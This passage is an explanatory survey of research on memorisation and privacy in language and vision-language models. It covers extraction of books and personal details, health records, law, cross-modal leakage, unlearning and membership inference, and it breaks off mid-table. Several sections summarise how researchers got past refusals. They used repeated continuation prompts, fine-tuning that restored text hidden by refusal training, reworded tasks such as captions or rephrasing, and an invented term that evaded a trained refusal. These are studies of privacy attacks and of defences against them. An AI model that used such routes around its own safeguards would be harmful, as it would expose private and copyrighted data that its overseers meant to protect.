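In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted contact details from GPT-2 using only prompts. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, although its developer had trained it not to behave this way. Both attacks recovered scattered snippets. Recent work is mostly about books, because authors are suing AI companies and want to know whether the models contain their work. Researchers can also easily compare a model's output with the original book.

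Cooper and colleagues tested 17 models with published parameters on 50 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They computed $p$ for 50-token passages throughout each book. Anyone with a model's parameters can compute the probability of each token directly, so they did not need to estimate $p$ from repeated queries.

| Model (year) | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with p of at least 1% | Share with p of at least 50% | Share of *Sandman Slim* with p of at least 1% |
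|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B (2023) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorised hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the developer of the Llama models, over their training. But given just the first line of *Harry Potter*, the same model could generate nearly the whole book. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the largest models do not memorise most books, and that an average memorisation rate is a poor guide to any particular book. An average is also a poor guide to how much a model has memorised about any particular person.

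Popularity explains much of the difference in how much of each book can be extracted. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found that they could extract more of the text of more popular books from the Llama 3 70B models. They treat popularity as a sign of how many copies, quotations and excerpts were in the training data.

These models had published parameters, and many had not been trained to refuse requests. Commercial chatbots have this training and also use filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models, all released in 2025, between mid-August and mid-September of that year. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They scored the output by counting only long passages that matched the book almost word for word.

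| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Did the researchers have to get past refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

These results do not rank the models by how much they had memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the best run. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4.0 per cent because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so that figure does not measure how much text its parameters held.

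The result for *Harry Potter* is also unusual. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, most of which they already knew Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, output two of the eleven almost in full. Anthropic no longer offered that model in its chat interface by the end of November 2025, but the method still worked on some of the other systems in December.

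### Text that comes back after fine-tuning

A model that refuses to repeat a book may still have stored it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested this with GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (both 2025). They fine-tuned each model on an ordinary writing task, expanding plot summaries into full passages, with examples from one set of books. They then gave each model summaries of passages from 81 other books and collected 100 answers for each passage. They discounted any wording that a prompt shared with the book.

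Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's answers matched 7.4 per cent of the average book, and no match was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. The choice of training author made little difference. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated writers.

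The headline percentages include many short matches. Liu and colleagues counted a word as recovered if it was part of a match of at least five words in any of the 100 answers. When they trained on Murakami and tested on other authors, the average coverage was 48.5 per cent, but about three quarters of that came from matches of five to nine words. Matches of 50 words or more made up only 5.6 per cent of the coverage, or under 3 per cent of the average book. Some books were far more exposed, with such long matches covering 68.9 per cent of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's answers.

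Two further experiments make it unlikely that the models produced the right words because fine-tuning had taught them to write like novelists. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and were almost certainly in the original training data, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's in tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, the models reproduced almost no long passages. The researchers think that fine-tuning on text already used to train a model restores its access to other text from the same period of training.

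The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 405B (2024) before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse requests. The original version reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book, and the later version between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the later version on Murakami raised this to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent, which shows that training the model to refuse had hidden the text without removing it.

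The models often produced a passage from a different part of the book than the one summarised. This was true of about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, and these passages tended to be similar in meaning to the summary. If the same is true of personal text, a question about dizziness and epilepsy drugs might bring up Hanne's post even though the attacker had never seen it, but nobody has shown this for a post that appeared only once.

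### From books to people

*Harry Potter* is one of the most copied texts on the internet, while Hanne's post is on one page. The number of copies is the best predictor of memorisation, and on that measure her post is much closer to *Sandman Slim*. A stranger also has no original to compare the text with, so if a model outputs three different email addresses for Hanne, the stranger has to work out whether any of them is hers.

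On the other hand, an email address is much shorter than a passage from a book, so a model has less to store. Studies that directly measure memorisation of personal details are therefore much better evidence than the book experiments, although their results conflict.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that researchers have overestimated the problem. They tested older multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. With 100 tokens of preceding text, the largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. Then they looked at how much of each answer was already in the prompt:

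$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{length of the longest stretch shared by prompt and detail}}{\text{length of the detail}}$$

The model was mostly working out the answer from the prompt. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

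Counting every correct completion as memorised is a serious problem in studies of email addresses, because a model can sometimes guess an address from its owner's name. Excluding addresses that contain the owner's name may overcorrect, because it also excludes some that the model had memorised. Comparing the model with one that never saw the address would be a fairer control. A correct guess can expose the owner to as much unwanted email as a memorised address, but removing the owner's post from the training data would not prevent the guess.

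*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found leakage even when the prompt contained almost no information. It gave GPT-J-6B (2021) an email header with the sender, recipient and subject all blank, 5,000 times. On average, the outputs contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails, a bankrupt energy company's public archive that was part of the training data. Company addresses follow a pattern, so some of these may be guesses rather than memorised text. Many addresses also recur across the archive's messages, so they are more like a popular book than Hanne's single post.

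One person's risk can also depend on other people's data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports experiments in which some email addresses could be extracted from a model only after it was trained further on similar-looking addresses. Removing certain people's addresses and training again exposed other people's. So if a developer tests a model and cannot extract someone's address, it may still be extractable from the next version.

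The evidence is clearest for fine-tuning on private records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays containing real names, addresses and phone numbers, on invented job applications, and on medical cases with invented patient numbers. For the job applications and medical cases, they removed the document from the prompt before testing so that the model could not copy the answer from it.

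Fine-tuned models memorised more when the dataset was smaller, when training went on longer, and when each training step changed the parameters more. Model size had no consistent effect if training stopped at the usual point, when the error on unseen data was lowest. This differs from what Subramani and colleagues found for pre-training. A clinic that fine-tunes a larger model on its letters will therefore not necessarily see more memorisation, as long as it stops training by the usual point.

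The same stopping rule protected rare details least. In one experiment, 1 per cent of the training examples were requests for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that did not appear in the application. The model kept improving on the other 99 per cent, so training continued, and each extra round gave it another chance to memorise the random numbers. It memorised them far more strongly than when the researchers trained it on those examples alone. A phone number in an essay is similar, because it has no pattern to learn while most of the essay does. The paper is named after a training method that discourages this kind of memorisation and belongs with the other defences.

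### Health records

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to diagnose diseases, using 10,000 real inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. They left identifying details in the records to see how many the model would reproduce, then prompted it with part of each record.

| Identifying detail | Times the model repeated one |
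|---|---|
| Dates and ages | 2,212 |
| Names | 901 |
| Locations | 79 |
| Total | 3,192 |

The researchers checked each of these against the patient's notes. A correct age or date can still be a guess, so the names and locations are better evidence of memorisation, though some names may belong to doctors who signed the notes. In a manual check of 200 answers that resembled the original records, the researchers found 98 further sensitive details that the standard definition of health identifiers does not cover, such as a history of substance use. Removing names and dates from the clinic's letters would not remove the mentions of Hanne's seizures.

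Prompt length had a strong effect. The fine-tuned model reproduced a stretch of 30 tokens in 2.3 per cent of cases when prompted with 50 tokens of a record, and in 28.2 per cent when prompted with 500. The original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the records, did so in 7.2 per cent of cases with 500 tokens. Standard phrases are common in hospital notes and may account for a good part of the 28.2 per cent.

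In a related model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnosis kept improving until the seventh. This fits what Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found. By the time the model is best at diagnosis, it has already memorised some patients' details.

Some health models learn from coded records instead of text. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one that generates sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of hospital records with the identities removed. The researchers gave the model different amounts of a patient's record, left out any code that directly revealed a sensitive condition, and checked whether the model generated that condition in more than 30 per cent of its answers.

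The model never flagged a patient for a mental health condition when given only demographic information. When given the first 50 codes of the record, it flagged 202 patients and was correct for 72 per cent of them, but it found only 11 per cent of the patients who had such a condition. An attacker would already need to know a lot about a patient and would usually learn nothing more.

A model may answer correctly without having memorised the answer. One patient's record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model suggested HIV, as a doctor might. Another patient, aged 48, had gone to hospital after several falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its answers, though this record contained much less evidence for alcohol abuse than the first did for HIV.

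Tonekaboni and colleagues changed a patient's age and ran the model again to tell memorisation from generalisation. They reason that if the prediction depends on the exact age, the model may have memorised that patient. In the examples they show, the prediction stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. The test takes little compute but is not decisive, since many diseases depend on age. Training a second model without that patient's data would show whether the first had memorised it.

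The two health studies suggest different levels of risk for Hanne. The coded-record model revealed little to somebody who knew only a patient's age and sex. The text model repeated names and other details when given a long passage from the original record. Hanne's clinic's letters are text, and the clinic may have only a few hundred of them.

### Does a model contain a record in law?

Courts have started to ask whether a model is itself a copy of the works it has memorised. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not contain copies of the photographs it was trained on. US courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper reviewed it in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

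Lemley and Cooper expect courts to look at what a model does in practice. A model would contain a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. On this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter* but probably not *Sandman Slim*. They find this result unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely one under current US law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients at the time of writing.

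Whether a model contains copies of its training text has large practical consequences. Cooper and colleagues note that a court can order the destruction of infringing copies, and a model could count as one. Liu and colleagues add that copyright is territorial. A British court cannot rule on copying during training in the United States, but it could rule on a copy inside a model used in Britain.

Whether extraction is "straightforward" depends on whether a court should consider what an ordinary user would do or what a determined one could do. A chatbot that refuses to quote a book may reproduce it after cheap fine-tuning, and a passage with $p$ of 0.5 per cent takes a person all afternoon to extract but a script only a few minutes.

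Copyright would do little to help Hanne, because an email address is not a creative work, but data protection law does cover a single address. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model contains no personal data, since it stores only fragments of words and the relations between them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December.

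According to the Board, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and regulators have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. If a model fails, data protection law applies to the model itself as well as to its training data.

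The Board gave no number for "insignificant". Suppose the chance of getting Hanne's address is one in a million per attempt. The stranger would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of getting it, and would still have to recognise the right address among the wrong ones. That is probably not a means anyone is reasonably likely to use. If fine-tuning the model raised the chance to one in a hundred, 69 attempts would be enough for an even chance. A developer who publishes the parameters has to expect people to fine-tune them.

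In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about pseudonymised comments that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can realistically identify the people concerned. The case did not involve AI. If regulators apply the same reasoning to models, a model could contain personal data for its developer, who can check its outputs against the training set, but not for a company that only downloaded it.

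## Facts learned in one medium and recovered in another

In cross-modal leakage, a model learns a fact about somebody in one medium, such as photographs, and an attacker recovers it through another, such as text. Suppose a running club's website names Hanne Torvik in a photo caption. A stranger photographs her in the street, uploads the picture to a vision-language model and asks who she is. If the model answers "Hanne Torvik", it has probably linked her face to the caption. The leakage is cross-modal if the stranger types a description of her instead of uploading a photograph and the model still gives her name.

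Reading a fact off an image is different from recalling it from training. If the stranger uploads a picture of Hanne's driving licence and asks for the number, the model only has to read it, and could do so even if she had never appeared in any training data. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this "disclosure" and uses "retention" for leaks of information that the model kept from training. Using the buildings in a photograph to deduce where it was taken is attribute inference, not cross-modal leakage.

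### One hundred invented people

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this transfer between media using 100 invented people, who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Each had a name, a random three-digit "favourite number" and a set of attributes such as nationality, hairstyle and clothing. An image generator produced 100 training photographs of each person and one for testing. A language model wrote a matching set of descriptions, as if describing a friend.

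The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, to give a person's name. They trained one version only on photographs and another only on descriptions, then tested both on the photograph and description they had held back.

| Training data | Correct names from a new photograph | Correct names from a new description |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100% | 62–68% |
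| Descriptions | 35–36% | 100% |

These figures come from models that also learned the favourite numbers, so some are ranges. Facts transferred in both directions, but much better from images to text than from text to images, possibly because pre-training gives a model much more practice at putting pictures into words than at the reverse.

The 35 per cent probably includes some correct guesses. The researchers chose names to suit each person's nationality and gender, which had 16 possible combinations. A model that recognised only those two attributes and picked any name it had learned for that combination would be right about 16 per cent of the time.

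When training repeated a single photograph of each person, the model had adapted to those particular photographs after about 25 passes, and its accuracy on new ones fell. With a different photograph on every pass, accuracy became nearly perfect. The transfer rate, meaning how much accuracy in the other medium rises with accuracy in the training medium, stayed about the same.

Accuracy in the other medium also kept improving after accuracy in the training medium had nearly leveled off, especially when the model learned from photographs. Tests using only photographs would not have shown that this model was still getting better at naming people from descriptions.

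Larger models did not close the gap. Wen and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The larger ones were more accurate in both media, but the transfer rate hardly changed. Even at a constant transfer rate, an attacker can recover more names from descriptions if the model has learned more of them from photographs.

Adding captioned images to the training data increased the transfer rate, but only if they resembled the rest of the data. Extra pictures and descriptions of invented people helped, while everyday scenes from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, made little difference. Prompting the model to recall what it had learned in the other medium did not help. Foundation models train on many captioned photographs of people, so an experiment that fine-tunes on a single medium may understate how well facts transfer in practice. However, these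 models were trained on up to 100 pictures of each person, so the results may overstate transfer for someone like Hanne, who has only one.

### From a face to a name to a private fact

Wen and colleagues tested whether someone with a person's photograph could use a model to learn more than the person's name. They taught models to link people's appearances to their names and, separately, those names to favourite numbers. They then gave the models a photograph or description of a person and asked for the number directly.

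| How the model learned the names | Correct numbers from a photograph | Correct numbers from a description |
|---|---|---|
| From photographs | 65% | 27% |
| From descriptions | 5% | 11% |

The model that learned names from photographs could often produce a person's number from their face, although the two never appeared together in its training data. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because a person's photograph and their private details are often on different websites with only the name in common.

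The club's caption gives Hanne's real name, but she wrote about her epilepsy under a nickname. A model could therefore connect her face to her illness only if it could also link the nickname to her.

### Drawing a face without being able to describe it

Many newer models generate images as well as text, so an attacker can ask for memorised information in either form. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. They scored each answer against a checklist of details. The images got about 6 per cent of the details wrong and the descriptions 45 per cent, mostly by including things that are not on the posters.

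Film posters are on many websites, so the researchers also ran a controlled test with 600 artificial portraits, each with an invented name. They fine-tuned two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw the right face for each name. The models learned to do this accurately, but when given a name and asked multiple-choice questions about the person's eye colour, hair or accessories, they did barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning had changed only the language model's parameters, so the faces were stored in the same part of the system that failed to describe them.

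Wen and colleagues found strong transfer from images to text, which seems to contradict this result, but they tested a different task. Their model received a face and produced a name, and it could later recognise the same person from a description. The models in *Modal Aphasia* received a name, produced a face, and then had to describe that face in words. A similar problem is known within text, where a language model that has learned "A is B" may fail to answer when asked what B is. The amount that transfers between images and text therefore depends on which half of the association the attacker supplies, as well as on the medium of the training data.

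Aerni and colleagues also showed how this can defeat a safeguard. They taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89 per cent of requests that used the ordinary word, but only 24 per cent of those that used "secondary balance units". Similarly, a model trained to refuse requests for a picture of "Hanne Torvik" could still produce one when asked for a picture of the treasurer of her running club.

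### Removing a link in one medium

Someone who wants a model to forget a fact about them needs it removed in every medium. Wen and colleagues first tried a common unlearning method, which trains the model to do worse on the data it should forget, but it was hard to control and damaged the model overall. As a substitute, they gave every invented person a new name, continued training, and measured how often the model still gave the old one.

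The result depended on whether the relabelled data was in the medium from which the model had learned the names. When the model had learned from photographs, relabelling the photographs made it lose the old names about equally in both media. Relabelling the descriptions mostly stopped it from giving the old names for descriptions, but it still gave them for photographs. The model trained on descriptions showed the same pattern with the media swapped.

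Relabelling only approximates deletion. It teaches the model a wrong answer, but the right one may still rank second. The researchers had also taught the model the links only shortly before, by fine-tuning. They knew which medium the model had learned from, but the developer of a foundation model might not know whether the model had learned about Hanne from her photograph, from text, or from both.

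Balaji, Ren and Wang (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested unlearning of hazardous knowledge, not personal details, on three vision-language models that connect images to the language model in different ways. Here too, the effect carried over to the other medium only partly and unevenly. In some cases, unlearning through text worked well for images, but manipulating how text looked inside a picture readily brought the knowledge back. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) offers a benchmark for the same problem based on real-world facts. It uses different pictures for unlearning and for testing, so a model cannot pass by forgetting particular pictures.

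### Details that have nothing to do with the task

In the experiments with names and portraits, the private fact was what the model had to learn. Real photographs also contain details that no one is training the model on, like a phone number on the running club's banner. If $x$ is an image with a question about it, $y$ the right answer and $u$ the stray detail, the detail is irrelevant when

$$p(y\mid x,u)=p(y\mid x)$$

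The phone number does not help predict the answer, so one would expect the model to ignore it.

*Watch Out Your Album!* (Ju, Hua and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can pick up such details because they train on small batches. Suppose a batch contains eight images, and the banner happens to be in two whose right answer is "yes". Within that batch, the phone number looks like a clue, so the update makes "yes" slightly more likely when the number appears. These coincidences should cancel out on average over the whole dataset, but each update uses only one batch, so some trace may remain.

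Researchers stamped invented usernames and ID numbers on images and fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, to answer ordinary questions about what was in the pictures. They then showed the models images with a username but no ID, and asked for the ID. Neither model ever gave the right one. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states to distinguish usernames in the training images from new ones. For Qwen-VL, the classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

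That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the usernames were visible in the test images and there were only five in each group. A probe could learn to tell the groups apart without using anything the model had memorised. On one dataset, it was already right 85.5 per cent of the time before the model had trained on any of the usernames. In the main setting, each username also appeared on about a tenth of the training images, far more often than the club's banner would. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites the result as recovery of memorised information, but the probe only sorted usernames into seen and unseen and did not recover an ID number.

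Ju and colleagues also compared the gradients computed from images with and without the stamps. The stamps changed the gradients more when the batches were smaller, as the researchers' explanation predicts. But rotating the images or altering their brightness changed the gradients more than the stamps did, so a changed gradient does not prove that the model memorised anything.

Wen and colleagues ran a better-controlled version. They printed each person's favourite number on the photographs and trained the model only to give names. At test time, they compared the model's error on a photograph with the right number to its error with a number belonging to another person in the training data. The model had seen both numbers, so familiarity alone could not explain a difference. After 100 passes, comparing the errors identified the right number about 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent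 for guessing. When asked for the number, the model almost never gave the right one.

These results suggest that a model can store a weak link between a person and an incidental detail. An attacker would need Hanne's photograph and a list of candidate numbers to exploit this link, and would still often be wrong.

### How the wording of the task changes the leak

A model that refuses a direct question may reveal the same information when given a different task. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on images of forms that contained invented email addresses, phone numbers and US social security numbers. They then showed the models other forms and used five tasks to try to extract the memorised details. For instance, a prompt might state the number on the new form and ask the model to rephrase the sentence with another number from its memory.

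| Task | Idefics2: email addresses | Idefics2: social security numbers | PaliGemma: email addresses | PaliGemma: social security numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 33% | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Caption | 25% | 19% | 27% | 25% |
| Question about the image | 30% | 14% | 21% | 13% |
| Rephrasing | 27% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Classification | 3% | 3% | 9% | 0% |

No task was the most revealing for both models and both kinds of detail. LLaVA-1.5 refused most of the requests and leaked almost nothing.

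The training method mattered at least as much. The researchers trained another version of Idefics2 to distinguish correct descriptions of the forms from incorrect ones. This version revealed a memorised phone number 1 per cent of the time when asked for one directly and 29 per cent of the time when asked to rephrase a sentence, so testing it only with direct questions would have greatly understated the leakage.

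Adding an instruction to watch for private information helped one model, LLaVA-1.6, which then refused almost everything. In the same test of memorised details, Idefics2's rate for direct questions about email addresses rose from 33 to 54 per cent.

These numbers do not measure the risk to a particular person, because the attack tried to extract any memorised detail, whoever it belonged to. The training examples also spelled out in text the private details shown on the forms, which makes this a weaker test of transfer between media than the one by Wen and colleagues.

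Chen and colleagues also tested whether commercial models disclose private details in an image that the user supplies. GPT-4o refused every direct request for a social security number but revealed it in 60 per cent of captions. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Déjà vu in contrastive models

CLIP outputs embeddings rather than text or images, so a test of what it has memorised has to use those embeddings. The test also has to distinguish memorisation from ordinary correlation, just as tests on text have to rule out good guesses.

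*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) introduced a test for models trained on images alone. It checks whether a model can identify the main object in a training picture from a piece of the background. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the idea to CLIP. For Hanne's photograph, the test would work like this:

1. Train two CLIP models on separate random sets of image-text pairs. Her pair is in the training data of model A but not of model B.
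2. Compute the embedding of her caption with each model.
3. With each model, find the pictures in a separate public collection whose embeddings are closest to the caption's.
4. Use an object detector to count how many of the objects in those pictures are also in her photograph.

Her caption mentions a race but not the trees or the banner. Both models might retrieve pictures with trees, because races often take place outdoors. If model A's pictures contain more of the objects in her photograph than model B's do, the extra objects suggest that A memorised something about the photograph.

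For a whole dataset, the researchers compare the two models' precision, which is the share of objects in the retrieved pictures that also appear in the original:

$$\text{precision gap}=\frac{\#\{z:\text{prec}_A(z)>\text{prec}_B(z)\}-\#\{z:\text{prec}_A(z)<\text{prec}_B(z)\}}{|A|}$$

Here $z$ is a training pair from model A's set and $|A|$ is the number of such pairs. Without memorisation, each model would do better about equally often and the gap would be close to zero. With 10 million training pairs, the gap was 9.1 per cent. This is the difference between how often each model did better, not the share of its data that model A memorised. Model A might have done better on 40 per cent of the pairs and model B on 30.9 per cent, with ties on the rest.

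The gap shrank as the training set grew, but was still present at 50 million pairs. Some pairs were much more exposed than average. The models went through the data 200 times, and stopping after 20 passes reduced memorisation without removing it. Hiding a random 30 per cent of the words in each caption during training cut the gap from 9.1 to 3.4 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 25.2 to 24.1 per cent.

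Training a second CLIP model is expensive, and it is impossible for a published model that was trained on its whole dataset. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2024) replaces model B with an ordinary text-embedding model. This model finds public captions similar to the one being tested and predicts that the tested photograph contains the same objects as the pictures paired with those captions. On a downloadable CLIP model trained on about 15 million pairs, this test gave a precision gap of 7 per cent.

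The more efficient test and the original gave similar averages on the same trained models, but their results often differed on which objects in a given picture could be predicted from correlation alone. The more efficient test is therefore useful for comparing models, but Hanne could not rely on it to find out whether a model had memorised her photograph.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that counting objects misses other things a model can memorise, such as where objects are in a picture. Its measure, CLIPMem, compares how well the embeddings of an image and its caption match in a model trained with the pair and in one trained without it. Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026) explain in *MultiMem* that CLIPMem scores are highest for pairs whose caption does not fit the image. Their own measure extends the comparison to sound and video, and the most memorised examples are again those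 whose parts have little to do with each other. A personal name might count as such a caption, since nothing in a photograph of a runner suggests the words "Hanne Torvik", but these studies did not test names separately.

The harm from déjà vu memorisation is modest so far. The attacker sees pictures from a public collection, never Hanne's own, and learns at most that her photograph probably included a banner and some trees.

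### Facts that remain in an assistant's memory

Some assistants store what a user has told and shown them and look it up later. Suppose Hanne has used one for a year and asks it to forget that she has epilepsy. It deletes its note about the epilepsy but still has her photographs, including one with a pill organiser and another of a medical bracelet.

In *MEMLEAK*, Wang and Zhang used 38 invented users and 300 facts to test whether a vision-language model could recover deleted facts. They deleted each fact and the images attached to it, then asked the model to infer the fact from what was left. One deleted fact was that the user liked diving in warm tropical water. The model inferred this from images stored with other facts, including images of a dive watch and a coral reef.

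| What the model could use | Deleted facts recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.0% |
| Images from unrelated users | 0.3% |
| The user's remaining images | 12.0% |
| The user's remaining text | 18.3% |
| The deleted fact's own images, if the system had kept them | 48.7% |

Of the 36 facts that leaked through images, 17 did not leak through the remaining text, so checking only the text would have missed them. The researchers then used a model to search for remaining images related to each deleted fact, and removed those too. This step removed about a fifth of the remaining images and lowered the share of facts that leaked through images to 2.0 per cent. Only one of the six facts recovered after this step had leaked before, so part of the 2.0 per cent may be noise.

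The users were fictional, and the researchers instructed the image generator to show some of the facts. Repeating the experiment with real photographs gave 10.6 per cent, but the researchers found those photographs by searching a stock library for the text of each fact, so a person's own photographs might reveal more or less.

These leaks come from stored data, not from the model's parameters. When the store was empty, the model recovered no facts about the users. Deleting the right photographs would therefore help Hanne, while retraining the model would not. Deleting photographs is also much easier than removing a fact from a trained model.

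### Does imperfect transfer protect people?

The gap between media offers only partial protection. Going by the results of Wen and colleagues, if a model learned Hanne's name from a written description, a stranger with only her photograph would get the name about a third of the time. Since the gap persisted in larger models, scaling up alone would not remove this protection.

But this protection depends on the attacker having material only in a different medium from the one the model learned from. A stranger who has both a photograph and a description of Hanne can try both, so her risk depends on whichever works better. Trying another medium or wording takes very little effort. The protection is also weaker for facts learned from photographs, since most of the names learned from images could be recovered from text.

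The same gap makes testing less reliable for developers. A developer who audited the models in *Modal Aphasia* only through text would have concluded that they had learned almost nothing about faces they could draw accurately. One who used descriptions to remove a name from a model, and then tested it only with descriptions, would have reported success while the model still recognised the photographs. These failures are better established than the protection because the experiments measured them directly, while the protection depends on an assumption about what attackers have.

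A trace that a probe can detect isn't always a leak. If direct questions recover nothing and the best statistical test is right 70 per cent of the time, that trace poses little risk to most people today. The risk is greater if the model's parameters are published, because an attacker can keep a copy and try better methods on it later.

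## Testing whether a person's data was used in training

A model trained on Hanne Torvik's forum post may never repeat it but still process it slightly differently from a post it has never seen. Membership inference uses such differences to decide whether a record was in the training data. The tester already has the record, so they learn only whether the model was trained on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, treat this as a hypothesis test. They imagine a developer who has collected Hanne's post and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. Under the null hypothesis $H_0$ the model $f$ trained without the post $x$, and under $H_1$ it trained with it. The tester computes a score $T(f,x)$ and answers "member" if the score falls in some chosen range $S$. Two error rates describe the test:

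$$\text{true-positive rate}=P(T(f,x)\in S\mid H_1)$$

$$\text{false-positive rate}=P(T(f,x)\in S\mid H_0)$$

Many papers summarise a test by its AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test can have a decent AUC and still be useless as evidence that a particular person's data was used, so it also helps to know what share of members it catches when it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of non-members.

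### The loss test and the calibrated test

The simplest test computes the model's error on the record, called the loss, and classifies the record as a "member" of the training data if the loss is below a threshold. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. "Thanks, this helped me a lot!" has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, while Hanne's complaint about her drug and the seven-mountain hike may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it.

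A calibrated test asks instead what loss to expect on this particular post. The best-known version is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA:

1. Train many reference models that resemble the target, some with the post and some without it.
2. Record each reference model's score on the post, and fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with it and another to the rest.
3. Compute the target model's score $s$ on the post and compare how well the two curves explain it.

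$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. Suppose the loss on Hanne's post averages 2.8 in models trained with it and 3.0 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss on the post is 2.82, then $\Lambda\approx5$, so this loss is about five times as likely if the model was trained on her post as if it wasn't.

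Calibration takes a lot of compute. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in most attacks. The same reference models can be used to test many records, because each model trains on a random half of a common pool. But the reference models have to resemble the target, so testing a foundation model this way would require 128 full pre-training runs on data that its developer usually keeps secret.

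*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes RMIA, a method that takes less compute. It needs fewer reference models because it also compares the record with many others from the same population. Hayes and colleagues tried RMIA and found LiRA more effective on their models.

### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a test catches 10 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members. How far to trust a positive result depends on how many of the candidates are members in the first place. If that share is $\pi$, then

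$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. For 100,000 candidates:

| | Half are members | One in a thousand is a member |
|---|---|---|
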